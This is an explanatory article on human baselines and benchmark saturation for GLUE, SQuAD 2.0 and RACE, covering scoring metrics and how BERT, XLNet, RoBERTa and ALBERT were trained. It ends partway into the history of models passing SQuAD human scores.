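# Human baselines and benchmark saturation on GLUE, SQuAD 2.0 and RACE

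## What the three benchmarks ask, and how answers are scored

In language-model research, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions with stored answers that researchers use to compare systems. SQuAD 2.0, RACE and GLUE are benchmarks of English-language understanding from 2017 and 2018. Researchers also published a human baseline for each, which is the score that people got on the same kind of question. People were well ahead at first, but between 2018 and 2021 language models caught up, and on several tests they scored higher than the people had. A table of scores doesn't show what a question looks like, how much credit a partly correct answer earns, or how many people the human baseline is based on, but how much the results mean depends on these details.

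### A question from each

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, is a reading test based on Wikipedia articles. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) hired crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to write questions about a paragraph and highlight the answer in it. The answer is always a span, a run of words copied from the text. For the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", the span is "gravity".

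Because that design guaranteed an answer somewhere in the paragraph, a system could pick the likeliest-looking phrase without checking whether it answered the question. To address this, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, created SQuAD 2.0 by adding 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer. The crowdworkers who wrote them had to make sure that the paragraph contained a decoy, a phrase of the right type to be the answer. For example, one paragraph from the article on the Endangered Species Act mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and, directly afterwards, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph doesn't name the treaty, so the correct response is to abstain, and "Bald Eagle Protection Act" is the decoy. Roughly half of all wrong answers to the unanswerable questions,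 from people and from computer systems, matched the decoy exactly.

RACE (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) is a multiple-choice benchmark with 27,933 passages and 97,687 questions, collected from English exams that teachers in China wrote for pupils aged 12 to 18. Each question has four options, one of them correct. In one passage, a young woman named Alice Brown hands a letter back to the mailman, saying she can't afford the postage. A gentleman pays it for her. She then explains that she didn't need the letter, because she already knew from marks on the envelope that her fiancé was well and had found work. One of the questions is why she handed the letter back.

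- A. She didn't know whose letter it was.
- B. She had no money for the postage.
- C. She didn't want to open it.
- D. She already knew what it would tell her.

The exam's answer is D. A reader who only matches words will choose B, which is what Alice says. Crowdworkers who sorted a sample of 500 RACE questions judged that 59% needed some reasoning beyond matching words or recognizing a paraphrase. The comparable figure for the original SQuAD was about 20%.

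GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a set of nine tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues assembled from existing datasets (*GLUE*, 2018). In seven of them, a model must judge how two texts relate. The largest, MNLI, tests natural language inference, which means deciding whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. One pair is "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy." The dataset labels this pair "neutral". The speaker does eat dairy, but the first sentence gives no reason for it.

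For *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), Williams, Nangia and Bowman gave a crowdworker the first sentence and asked for three others: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. For the development and test questions, four more workers then labelled each pair, and the majority of the five labels became the reference answer against which people and models are scored. On the vegetarian pair, one annotator chose "follows".

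The nine tasks differ enormously in size, as the counts from Wang and colleagues show.

| Task | What the system has to decide | Training examples | Test examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence acceptable English? | 8,500 | 1,000 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 67,000 | 1,800 | Accuracy |
| MRPC | Do two sentences from the news mean the same? | 3,700 | 1,700 | Accuracy and F1 |
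| QQP | Are two questions from the website Quora equivalent? | 364,000 | 391,000 | Accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences, from 1 to 5? | 7,000 | 1,400 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | 20,000 | Accuracy |
| QNLI | Does this Wikipedia sentence contain the answer to the question? | 105,000 | 5,400 | Accuracy |
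| RTE | Does one text follow from another, yes or no? | 2,500 | 3,000 | Accuracy |
| WNLI | Does the sentence still follow when a noun replaces its pronoun? | 634 | 146 | Accuracy |

Wang and colleagues built GLUE's QNLI task by pairing SQuAD questions with single sentences from their paragraphs, so GLUE and SQuAD are not fully independent.

### Training, hidden tests and leaderboards

Researchers divide a benchmark into training, development and test sets. Models learn from the training set, and teams use the development set to try out variants and choose settings. Both sets have public answers. The test set gives the final score. SQuAD 2.0 has 130,319 training questions, 11,873 development questions and 8,862 test questions. All the questions about an article go into the same set, so no system is tested on an article it has trained on. RACE has 87,866 training questions and just under 5,000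 in each of the other two sets.

A test loses value if teams can tune their models to its answers, and the three benchmarks guard against this to different degrees. Stanford University, which runs the SQuAD website, keeps the test set private and runs each team's submitted model on it. GLUE's organisers release the test sentences without labels and score the predictions that teams upload. Teams can upload at most twice a day, because unlimited attempts would let them work towards the hidden labels by trial and error. Anyone can download RACE, and teams score their own models, so a RACE result depends more on the reporting team's discipline.

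The scores appear on a public ranking called a leaderboard. SQuAD's leaderboard lists the human score in the top row and labels most entries as either a single model or an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several trained models. The distinction matters when dating the point at which models passed a human baseline, because an ensemble can pass it months before any single model does.

Nearly all the models in this history learned in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns general patterns of the language from a large amount of ordinary, unlabelled text. In fine-tuning, it trains further on the benchmark's own labelled examples. For *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) took the pre-trained version of BERT that Google had released and fine-tuned it on each GLUE task. Unlike a chatbot, each fine-tuned copy does only one task. The copy for CoLA sorts sentences into acceptable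 and unacceptable, after training on as many as 5,000 labelled sentences from the same collection as the test.

### Accuracy, F1 and Matthews correlation

RACE scores systems only on accuracy, the share of questions they get right. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25%.

Accuracy can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. In WNLI's test set, 65% of the pairs are labeled "does not follow", so a system that always gives that answer, without reading the pairs, scores 65.1. None of the models that Wang and colleagues tried in 2018 scored higher.

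For the two paraphrase tasks GLUE therefore adds a second number, F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of pairs the system called paraphrases that really are paraphrases. Recall is the share of the real paraphrases that it found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is low if either is low. On QQP, where 63% of the pairs are not paraphrases, a system that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 63% and an F1 of zero. But F1 can also overstate how good a system is, so an MRPC F1 in the eighties is much less impressive than it sounds. In MRPC, 68% of the pairs are paraphrases, so a system that always answers "yes" has a recall of 100%, a precision of 68% and an F1 of 81%.

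CoLA has its own measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient. It uses all four possible outcomes of a yes-or-no judgement: true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1, and uninformed guessing scores 0 no matter how unevenly the labels are split. Suppose 70 of 100 sentences are acceptable, and a system correctly labels 60 of those but only 15 of the 30 unacceptable ones. Its accuracy is 75%, but its Matthews correlation is (60 × 15 − 15 × 10) / √(75 × 70 × 30 × 25), or about 0.38. GLUE multiplies this by 100, so a CoLA score of 38 means a correlation of 0.38, not 38% accuracy.

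STS-B systems predict a similarity score instead of a label, so they are also scored by correlation. Pearson correlation measures how closely the predicted scores and the human ratings follow a rising straight line, while Spearman correlation measures only how closely their rank orders agree.

The overall GLUE score is the plain average of the nine task scores, and a task with two metrics is scored as their average. The best model in the 2018 paper scored 90.4 on SST-2, 33.6 on CoLA and 70.0 overall. Because the tasks are weighted equally, WNLI's 146 test questions count for as much as QQP's 391,000, and one more right answer on WNLI raises the overall score by almost 0.08 points. A few of WNLI's pronoun questions can therefore decide the order of two systems that are a few tenths of a point apart.

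### Exact match and F1 on SQuAD

Spans are scored differently because two people can highlight different words and both be right. SQuAD uses two metrics. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to a reference answer. F1 applies the formula above to words. Precision is the share of words in the given answer that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of words in the reference that also occur in the given answer.

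The SQuAD 2.0 scoring code, in the copy on Hugging Face (a company that hosts models and datasets), converts the reference answer and the submitted answer to lower case and removes punctuation and articles before comparing them. In an example from the 2016 paper, the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and someone answers "monsoon trough". Removing "the" leaves four words in the reference answer.

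- Exact match: 0, since the two strings differ.
- Precision: 2/2 = 1, since both words of the answer are in the reference.
- Recall: 2/4 = 0.5, since the answer has two of the reference's four words.
- F1: 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67.

Rajpurkar and colleagues chose this pair to show how people lose points on SQuAD. They found that most mismatches between human answers came from optional words like these, not from disagreement about the answer. A person who fully understands the paragraph can lose all of the EM credit and a third of the F1 credit by ending the highlight in a different place. A fine-tuned model, by contrast, has learned from tens of thousands of examples that show where crowdworkers tend to stop.

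Each test question has several reference answers from different people, and the code uses the best match, which softens the penalty. If one other worker had highlighted just "monsoon trough", the answer above would have earned full marks. F1 also sometimes gives credit to wrong answers. "Migratory Bird Conservation Act" is wrong when the reference is "Bald Eagle Protection Act", but it scores 0.25 because both contain the word "act".

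On unanswerable questions, abstaining scores 1 on both metrics and any other response scores 0. Nearly half of the SQuAD 2.0 test questions are unanswerable, so a program that always abstains gets an F1 of 48.9. That is the sensible floor for interpreting SQuAD 2.0 scores.

### Three meanings of "human performance"

The human figures beside these scores were not all measured the same way. For the first version of SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues had at least three answers to each test question, and they treated one as the human attempt and the others as references. This method scores only one person's answer per question, so every mistake by a tired or hurried worker counts in full. Rajpurkar and colleagues wrote in 2018 that it probably underestimates human performance.

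The human baseline for SQuAD 2.0 is a majority vote over an average of 4.8 answers per question. Nangia and Bowman also used a majority vote for GLUE, with five workers per question. Voting reduces the effect of individual mistakes. If five people each get a yes-or-no question right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. The actual gain is smaller because errors are not independent, since a confusing question misleads several people at once. Even so, a majority-vote baseline measures the performance of a small group, and a model that outscores one person may score below it.

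RACE adds another kind of figure, a human ceiling, which is an estimate of the best score a careful person could get, given that some questions have no single correct answer. Crowdworkers scored 73.3% on a sample of the questions. Lai and colleagues suspected that some of them had not read the long passages carefully, so they went through the same sample by hand, set aside wrong answers and ambiguous questions, and arrived at a ceiling of 94.5%, which is not a score anyone got by taking the test. A model at 85% would be well above human performance if measured against the crowdworkers' score, but well below it if measured against the ceiling.

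Score ceilings are below 100% because the reference answers contain errors and judgement calls. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the SQuAD 2.0 questions labelled unanswerable and found that 7 had an answer. In MNLI's source data, all five annotators agreed on only 58% of the pairs, and about 2% had no majority label. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore partly reflect better prediction of what annotators wrote down.

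A model passes a human baseline when it scores higher than the single published human score, which can happen while the leading models' scores still differ clearly. This is different from saturation, which *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines as the state in which the top models score near a benchmark's ceiling and too close together for it to distinguish them.

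## BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT: how each was trained and what each change gained

Before 2018, researchers usually designed a separate neural network for each benchmark and trained most of it on that benchmark's own labelled examples. ELMo (2018) improved such networks by giving them extra input from two language models trained on ordinary text, one to predict the next word and the other to predict the previous word. For OpenAI's first GPT model, described the same year in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues instead pre-trained one network on more than 7,000 unpublished books and then fine-tuned all of it on each task, adding only a small output layer. It averaged 74.7 across eight GLUE tasks, against 59.9 for the same network without pre-training. When they replaced its Transformer design with an LSTM, an older kind of network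 that processes text one word at a time, the average fell to 69.1. BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT all follow GPT's method of pre-training and fine-tuning. They differ in what the network predicts during pre-training, how much text it trains on, and how much computation the training used.

### BERT: predicting hidden words from both sides

GPT works from left to right, so its representation of a word cannot use the words after it, which is a handicap on a test like SQuAD. *XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the sentence "Thom Yorke is the singer of Radiohead" and a question asking who the singer of Radiohead is. A left-to-right network represents "Thom Yorke" without using the word "Radiohead", so nothing in that representation marks the name as the answer.

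Google's BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers; Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) removes the restriction. The model first splits a text into word pieces, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones, from a vocabulary of 30,000. Each piece becomes a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the piece's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers that share the same structure. In each layer, a step called self-attention computes how much weight each piece should give every other piece in the input and mixes their vectors accordingly. A small feed-forward network then transforms each mixed vector separately. This design is called a Transformer encoder. After a dozen layers, the vector for "bank" can differ considerably between a text about rivers and one about loans.

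Devlin and colleagues built BERT in two sizes. BERT-base has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a size they chose to match GPT. BERT-large has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters.

A network with access to both sides of a word can't learn by predicting the next word, because the answer is already in its input. Devlin and colleagues therefore hid words and trained BERT to restore them. The procedure picks 15% of the word pieces at random, and the network has to predict the original piece at each of those places. With "hairy" picked in the sentence "my dog is hairy", one of three things happens:

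- 80% of the time, a special mask symbol replaces the word.
- 10% of the time, a random word replaces it, as in "my dog is apple".
- 10% of the time, the word stays as it is.

In a full-length input of 512 pieces, that means predicting about 77, of which about 61 are masked. The other two cases are included because the mask symbol never appears in a benchmark question. If the network only made predictions at masked positions, training would not push it to keep a useful vector for ordinary words. The precaution made little difference to fine-tuned models. On MNLI, the version with the 80/10/10 rule scored 84.2, and a version that always used the mask scored 84.3.

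BERT had a second pre-training task, next-sentence prediction. Each input contained two stretches of text. In half the inputs the second stretch followed the first in the corpus, in the other half it came from a random place in the corpus, and the network had to predict which. Devlin and colleagues added this task because many benchmark tasks, such as natural language inference, depend on how two texts relate. The finished model predicted correctly 97% to 98% of the time.

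BERT was trained on BooksCorpus, a collection of books with 800 million words, and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. Training ran for a million steps, or about 40 passes through the text. In each step, the network processed a batch of 256 sequences and then adjusted its parameters. Training BERT-large took four days on 64 of Google's TPU chips.

GPT was trained only on the books, with a quarter as many words per batch, so BERT's higher scores could have come from the extra training alone. Devlin and colleagues tested this with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time and leaves the rest unchanged. These are the results for BERT-base on the development sets.

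| Version | MNLI | QNLI | MRPC | SST-2 | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BERT-base | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
| Without next-sentence prediction | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| Also left to right, like GPT | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 77.8 |

Switching back to left-to-right prediction lowered the score by about 10 points on SQuAD 1.1 and by half a point on SST-2, the film-review task. The SQuAD comparison is a little unfair to the left-to-right model, which has to mark where an answer begins without using the text that follows. Adding a bidirectional layer on top during fine-tuning raised its SQuAD score to 84.9, still well below the 87.9 scored before the switch.

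Larger BERT models were also more accurate. Accuracy on MNLI rose from 77.9 with a 3-layer model to 86.6 with BERT-large. On MRPC, which has fewer than 4,000 training examples, it rose from 79.8 to 87.8. Researchers had long known that larger models do better on large-scale tasks such as machine translation. Devlin and colleagues believed they were the first to show convincingly that very large models also do better on very small tasks, provided they have had enough pre-training.

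### Turning the network into a test-taker

After pre-training, BERT can fill gaps in text, but it needs a tiny output layer, often called a head, to pick an answer option or highlight a span.

For GLUE's sentence-pair tasks, BERT takes both sentences as one input, with a special marker in front and a separator between them. The network's final vector for that marker, C, represents the whole input. The head multiplies C by one set of weights per label and converts the results into probabilities. For the three labels of MNLI, BERT-large needs 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 new weights.

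For SQuAD, the input is the question followed by the paragraph, and the head consists of two new vectors, S for the start of the answer and E for the end. If Tᵢ is the final vector of word piece i, the probability that the answer starts there is

P(start = i) = exp(S · Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S · Tⱼ)

and the formula for the end has E in place of S. The score of a span from i to j is S · Tᵢ + E · Tⱼ, and the system gives the highest-scoring span that doesn't end before it starts. For the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, Devlin and colleagues treated "no answer" as a span that starts and ends at the front marker, with the score S · C + E · C. The system answers only if the best real span beats that score by more than a threshold, which they set to whatever value gave the best F1 on the development set. How readily BERT abstains is therefore tuned to the benchmark's own mix of questions. XLNet and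 RoBERTa have a separate classifier that decides whether a question is answerable, trained together with the span head.

For the multiple-choice questions in RACE, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, made four inputs per question, each containing the passage, the question and one option. The head gives each input a single score, and the option with the highest score is the model's answer. The network scores each option without access to the other three, so it can't rule one out by comparing it with another, as a pupil would. They shortened any passage that took an input over the limit of 512 word pieces.

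Fine-tuning then adjusts all the parameters, old and new, on the benchmark's training set. This takes little compute. Devlin and colleagues say that anyone with the pre-trained model could reproduce each of their results in at most an hour on one Cloud TPU, and the SQuAD 1.1 model took about 30 minutes. On the small GLUE datasets, fine-tuning BERT-large sometimes failed, so they ran it several times with different random starting points and kept the run that did best on the development set.

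### XLNet: predicting words in a random order

Yang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Google, had two objections to masking. One was the mask symbol itself, which is present in pre-training and absent afterwards. The other was that BERT predicts each hidden word independently of the other hidden words. Take "New York is a city" with "New" and "York" hidden. BERT's training maximizes

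log p(New | is a city) + log p(York | is a city)

and neither term connects "York" with "New". As far as this exercise goes, "Los York" could be as good a completion as "New York". A left-to-right model doesn't have that problem, since it predicts "York" after "New", but it can't use the words on the right.

XLNet keeps the one-word-after-another scheme and changes the order. For a text of T words, let z be a random ordering of the positions 1 to T, and let z(t) be the t-th position in that ordering. The training objective is to maximize

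E_z [ Σₜ log p(x_z(t) | x_z(1), …, x_z(t−1)) ]

where the sum runs over t from 1 to T and E_z is the average over orderings. Suppose the text is "Cats chase small mice" and the ordering is 3, 2, 4, 1. The network then predicts

1. "small", with no other word to go on;
2. "chase", given "small";
3. "mice", given "small" and "chase";
4. "Cats", given the other three.

The four words in "Cats chase small mice" can be predicted in 24 different orders. In some orders XLNet predicts "small" from "mice", and in others from "Cats" and "chase", so over many orders it learns to use context from both sides. It needs no mask symbol, and its prediction of a word can depend on words it has already predicted, as "York" should depend on "New".

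Only the order of prediction changes, and the network always has each word's true position in the sentence. To predict "mice", the network needs the position, fourth, but must not have access to the word itself. To predict "Cats" afterwards, it needs both the word "mice" and its position. XLNet therefore computes two vectors for each position, one with only the position and the surrounding context, and one that also includes the word. After pre-training, it drops the first kind and works like an ordinary Transformer.

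Words early in an ordering are nearly impossible to predict, which slowed training in the first trials. Yang and colleagues therefore scored only the predictions for about the last sixth of each ordering. This means XLNet learns from around 17% of the words in a text at a time, only slightly more than BERT's 15%.

XLNet also differs from BERT in ways unrelated to word order. Its network is based on Transformer-XL, which stores vectors from the previous stretch of text for reuse and encodes the distance between words instead of their absolute positions. It was also trained on far more text, a total of 32.9 billion word pieces, of which BERT's two sources supplied 3.9 billion. About 20 billion came from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and the rest from news text and another web collection. The final version trained for 500,000 steps with batches of 8,192 sequences, which took 5.5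 days on 512 TPU chips. The network still hadn't fully fitted its training text when training ended.

### RoBERTa: the same model, trained for longer

A month after XLNet appeared, Liu and colleagues at Facebook AI and the University of Washington published a replication of BERT. They kept its architecture and masked-word objective but changed how they trained it. They concluded that Google's researchers had stopped training BERT far too early.

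Liu and colleagues started with small experiments on models the size of BERT-base. The original BERT code chose which words to hide before training, making ten versions of each text, so 40 passes over the data repeated each version four times. Liu and colleagues instead chose the hidden words anew each time a text was used. This barely changed the scores. SQuAD 2.0 F1 rose from 78.3 to 78.7, and MNLI accuracy fell from 84.3 to 84.0.

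Liu and colleagues' test of next-sentence prediction contradicted the result of Devlin and colleagues, whose model lost 3.5 points on QNLI without the task. Liu and colleagues' model scored 78.7 on SQuAD 2.0, 84.0 on MNLI and 64.2 on RACE with the task, and 79.7, 84.7 and 65.6 without it when each input came from one continuous document. They suggest that Devlin and colleagues may have removed the task but kept feeding the network two separate segments, which came from unrelated places half the time. The network would then have had shorter runs of coherent text and no benefit from the break between segments. Using pairs of single sentences as inputs lowered the SQuAD 2.0 score to 76.2, probably because the network needs long passages to learn how distant words relate.

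The RoBERTa paper also compared batch sizes, with total computation held constant. A million steps with 256 sequences per batch gave 84.7 on MNLI, 125,000 steps with about 2,000 gave 85.2, and 31,000 steps with about 8,000 gave 84.6. The largest batches had no clear advantage in accuracy, but they are easier to spread over many chips, which made much longer training practical.

Liu and colleagues then trained a model with BERT-large's architecture, adding text and training time in stages. They added 76 gigabytes of news articles, 38 of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and 31 of story-like web text, which brought the total from 16 to 160 gigabytes. All scores are from the development sets.

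| Model | Text | Steps × batch size | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, as published | 13 GB | 1 million × 256 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 93.7 |
| RoBERTa, books and Wikipedia | 16 GB | 100,000 × 8,000 | 87.3 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| With more text | 160 GB | 100,000 × 8,000 | 87.7 | 89.3 | 95.6 |
| Trained longer | 160 GB | 300,000 × 8,000 | 88.7 | 90.0 | 96.1 |
| Trained longer still | 160 GB | 500,000 × 8,000 | 89.4 | 90.2 | 96.4 |

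(The 13 and 16 gigabytes are the same two sources, probably cleaned differently.)

The total gain on SQuAD 2.0 is 7.6 points, and 5.5 of them came before any new text was added. Those 5.5 points can't all be credited to the small changes above, none of which added much more than a point at base size. The second row also represents about three times as much training as the first, counted in sequences, and RoBERTa's sequences were all full length, while BERT trained on sequences of 128 pieces for 90% of its steps. Using ten times as much text then added only 0.4 points, and training for five times as many steps added another 1.7.

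The extra text might have helped more with longer training, since 100,000 steps may have been too few for the network to benefit from it. The experiment can't test this because it has no run that combines the small corpus with 500,000 steps. The new text was also more varied than the old, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the effects of variety and quantity. Even the longest run showed no sign of overfitting, and they expected further training to help.

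### ALBERT: fewer parameters, more computation

By autumn 2019 the largest models were reaching the memory limits of their chips. *ALBERT* (Lan, Chen et al., 2019) reduced the number of parameters in two ways and used the freed memory to build a much wider network.

ALBERT reduces its parameter count partly by shrinking the embedding table, which gives each word piece its starting vector. In BERT these vectors are as wide as the network's layers, so a vocabulary of V pieces and layers of width H need a table of V × H entries, which grows as the network is widened. Lan and colleagues reasoned that the starting vectors could be shorter because they only have to represent word pieces without context. ALBERT gives each piece a vector of length E = 128 and uses a second table to expand it to length H, for a total of V × E + E × H entries.

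ALBERT's larger saving in parameters comes from sharing weights across layers. A Transformer layer has about 12H² weights, with 4H² in the attention step and 8H² in the feed-forward network. BERT-large stores separate weights for each of its 24 layers, while ALBERT stores the weights for one layer and reuses them in every layer.

| | BERT-large | ALBERT-large | ALBERT-xxlarge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width H | 1,024 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
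| Embedding parameters | 30.7 million | 4.0 million | 4.4 million |
| Weights in one layer (12H²) | 12.6 million | 12.6 million | 201.3 million |
| Different layers stored | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of stored parameters | 333 million | 17 million | 206 million |
| Times a layer is applied | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| Layer multiplications per word piece | 302 million | 302 million | 2.4 billion |

Lan and colleagues report totals of 334, 18 and 235 million parameters. The last, for ALBERT-xxlarge, is higher than the sum here, but *A Comparative Evaluation Of Transformer Models For De-Identification Of Clinical Text Data* (2022) also counts 206 million in the Hugging Face version of the model.

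Reusing one stored layer (the bottom row of the table) reduced ALBERT's parameters but not its computation, because applying one layer 24 times takes as many multiplications as applying 24 different layers once each. ALBERT-large has about an eighteenth of BERT-large's parameters but trained only 1.7 times as fast, and most of that gain probably came from chips having fewer parameters to exchange. ALBERT-xxlarge, the version that set the records, needs about eight times as many multiplications per word piece as BERT-large, and in practice it trained about three times more slowly.

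Applying ALBERT-large's single layer repeatedly raised its scores without adding to its 18 million parameters. When Lan and colleagues applied the layer once, the model averaged 52.9 over five tasks. The average rose to 71.2 with three applications, 81.5 with twelve and 82.1 with 24, then slipped to 81.8 with 48.

In a base-sized model with E = 128, sharing parameters across layers lowered the average from 81.6 to 80.1, and almost all of the drop came from sharing the feed-forward weights. ALBERT is weaker than BERT at equal depth and width, with ALBERT-large averaging 82.4 and BERT-large 85.2. It overtakes BERT-large only when it is much wider, averaging 85.5 at a width of 2,048 and 88.7 at 4,096.

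ALBERT also replaced next-sentence prediction with sentence-order prediction, in which both texts come from the same document and the model has to tell whether they are in the right order or swapped. Lan and colleagues suspected that the original task was too easy because a random second text is usually about a different topic, which a model can detect without learning how one sentence leads to the next. The results supported this. A model trained on next-sentence prediction scored 52.0% on the ordering task, close to chance, while a model trained on ordering scored 86.5% on its own task and 78.9% on next-sentence prediction. The average score on the five benchmark tasks was 79.0 with neither training task, 79.2 with next-sentence prediction and 80.1 with sentence-order prediction. On RACE, which has long passages, sentence-order prediction scored 2.3 points higher than using neither.

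The record-setting ALBERT also masked runs of up to three words, added the extra text used for both XLNet and RoBERTa, and trained for up to 1.5 million steps. Its best leaderboard entries were ensembles.

### Better objectives or more training?

Each of these papers reported higher scores than the one before, and each changed several things at once. *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) estimated the number of arithmetic operations used to pre-train each model, so the models can be compared by training compute. The parameter counts below also come from that paper.

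| Model | Parameters | Pre-training text | Sequences processed | Computation (BERT-large = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 335 million | 16 GB | 0.26 billion | 1 |
| RoBERTa | 356 million | 160 GB | about 4 billion | 17 |
| XLNet-large | 360 million | 158 GB | about 4 billion | 21 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 235 million | all of the above | up to 6 billion | 163 |

Differences this large make it hard to tell from the published scores which objective is better. In one controlled comparison, Yang and colleagues trained an XLNet-large on BERT's two sources with BERT's settings and compared it with the best of three variants of BERT-large. XLNet scored higher on all eleven datasets, typically by a little over one point. The margin was 0.4 points on SST-2, 1.1 on MNLI and 2.3 on both SQuAD 2.0 and RACE. It was 7.2 on RTE, but RTE has only 2,500 training examples, and scores on such small tasks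 vary a good deal from run to run.

Not all of that gain comes from the permutation objective, since XLNet also uses the Transformer-XL design. A further ablation at base size separates the two. On SQuAD 2.0, BERT-base had an F1 of 76.3, Transformer-XL with BERT's masked-word objective reached 79.6, and Transformer-XL with the permutation objective reached 81.3. The objective therefore accounts for 1.7 of the 5 points. It is doubtful that the architecture accounts for the other 3.3, because Liu and colleagues got 79.7 from an ordinary BERT-base on the same sources, just by reimplementing it and dropping next-sentence prediction.

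Clark and colleagues tested the objection to the mask symbol raised in the XLNet paper by training a version of BERT with plausible substitute words in place of the masks. It scored 82.4 on GLUE, against 82.2 for normal BERT. The mismatch that XLNet avoids seems to be real but very small.

Clark and colleagues' own model, ELECTRA, is better evidence that objectives can matter. A small network replaces some words in a text with plausible alternatives, and the main network decides whether each word is the original. At base size, ELECTRA scored 85.0 on GLUE. When the main network learned from only 15% of the words, the score dropped to 82.4, so nearly all of the advantage was due to learning from every word, which XLNet's objective doesn't offer.

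Clark and colleagues also retrained BERT-large on XLNet's text with nearly four times the original computation. Its average on eight GLUE development sets rose from 84.0 to 87.2, and an ELECTRA model of the same size, trained with the same computation, reached 89.0. In that test, more training added 3.2 points and the new objective added 1.8. The second figure may be too high, because RoBERTa averaged 87.9 after 100,000 steps with slightly less computation and the old masked-word objective. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that their BERT scored notably worse than RoBERTa and that their models might have benefited from more tuning.

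Lan and colleagues trained ALBERT-xxlarge for 32 hours and BERT-large for 34 hours on the same text. ALBERT scored 1.5 points higher on average and 5.2 points higher on RACE, while the two tied on MNLI. A very wide network with shared layers therefore did better with about the same machine time, but the gain can't be credited to a new objective because the comparison is between a larger network and a smaller one. Yang and colleagues left ALBERT out of their later comparisons for this reason, arguing that its extra computation made it hard to draw scientific conclusions.

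Among these models, the only large gain from changing the training objective came from BERT's switch from left-to-right to two-sided prediction, which Devlin and colleagues tested with the data held constant. Later objectives added perhaps one or two points at equal compute, and longer training added more. Liu and colleagues said their results raised doubts about where the recent improvements had come from, though they added that rival methods might also improve with better tuning.

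After RoBERTa came out, Yang and colleagues retrained XLNet with RoBERTa's settings, using batches four times as large for the same number of steps. On the development sets, SQuAD 2.0 F1 rose from 88.8 to 90.6 and MNLI accuracy from 89.8 to 90.8. The retrained model was roughly level with RoBERTa on the GLUE tasks, averaging 89.2 against 88.9, but led by 1.2 points on SQuAD 2.0 and 2.2 on RACE. Yang and colleagues attributed its strength on long passages to Transformer-XL, which is consistent with these larger leads. The 1.8-point gain on SQuAD 2.0 came from new training settings rather than a new way of modelling language, and a gain of that size can move a model from just below a human baseline to above it.

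## SQuAD 1.1 and 2.0: two human baselines and when models passed them

The first two systems to pass a human score on SQuAD beat it by 33 and 13 questions on a test of 9,533. Because these margins are so small, the date on which models overtook people depends on how Stanford's researchers measured human performance. They scored one crowdworker's answer per question for SQuAD 1.1 but took a majority vote of crowdworkers' answers for SQuAD 2.0.

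### One worker's answer per question

Rajpurkar and colleagues randomly picked 536 articles from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank, a measure of importance based on links. They dropped every paragraph shorter than 500 characters, which left 23,215 paragraphs. Crowdworkers in the United States and Canada then wrote up to five questions on each one. They were paid $9 an hour, and the suggested time was four minutes per paragraph. The task page blocked copying and pasting to encourage workers to use their own words.

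At least two more workers answered each question in the development and test sets. They were asked to highlight the shortest span that answered the question, at a suggested pace of five questions in two minutes, which comes to six cents of work per question at $9 an hour.

The human attempt was always the second answer to each question, and it scored 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1 on the test set.

*Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018), by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, gives an example of how much the human score can depend on the order of the answers. For a question about the home of the Scottish Parliament, one worker highlighted "Edinburgh" and two highlighted "Scottish Parliament building". If "Edinburgh" is the second answer, the human score for that question is 0 on both metrics, because it shares no word with the other two. If "Edinburgh" comes first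 or third, the human score is 100%. A model that answers "Edinburgh" gets full marks in both cases, because "Edinburgh" is one of the stored answers. Human answers on SQuAD 1.1 were always scored against one reference fewer than the models' answers.

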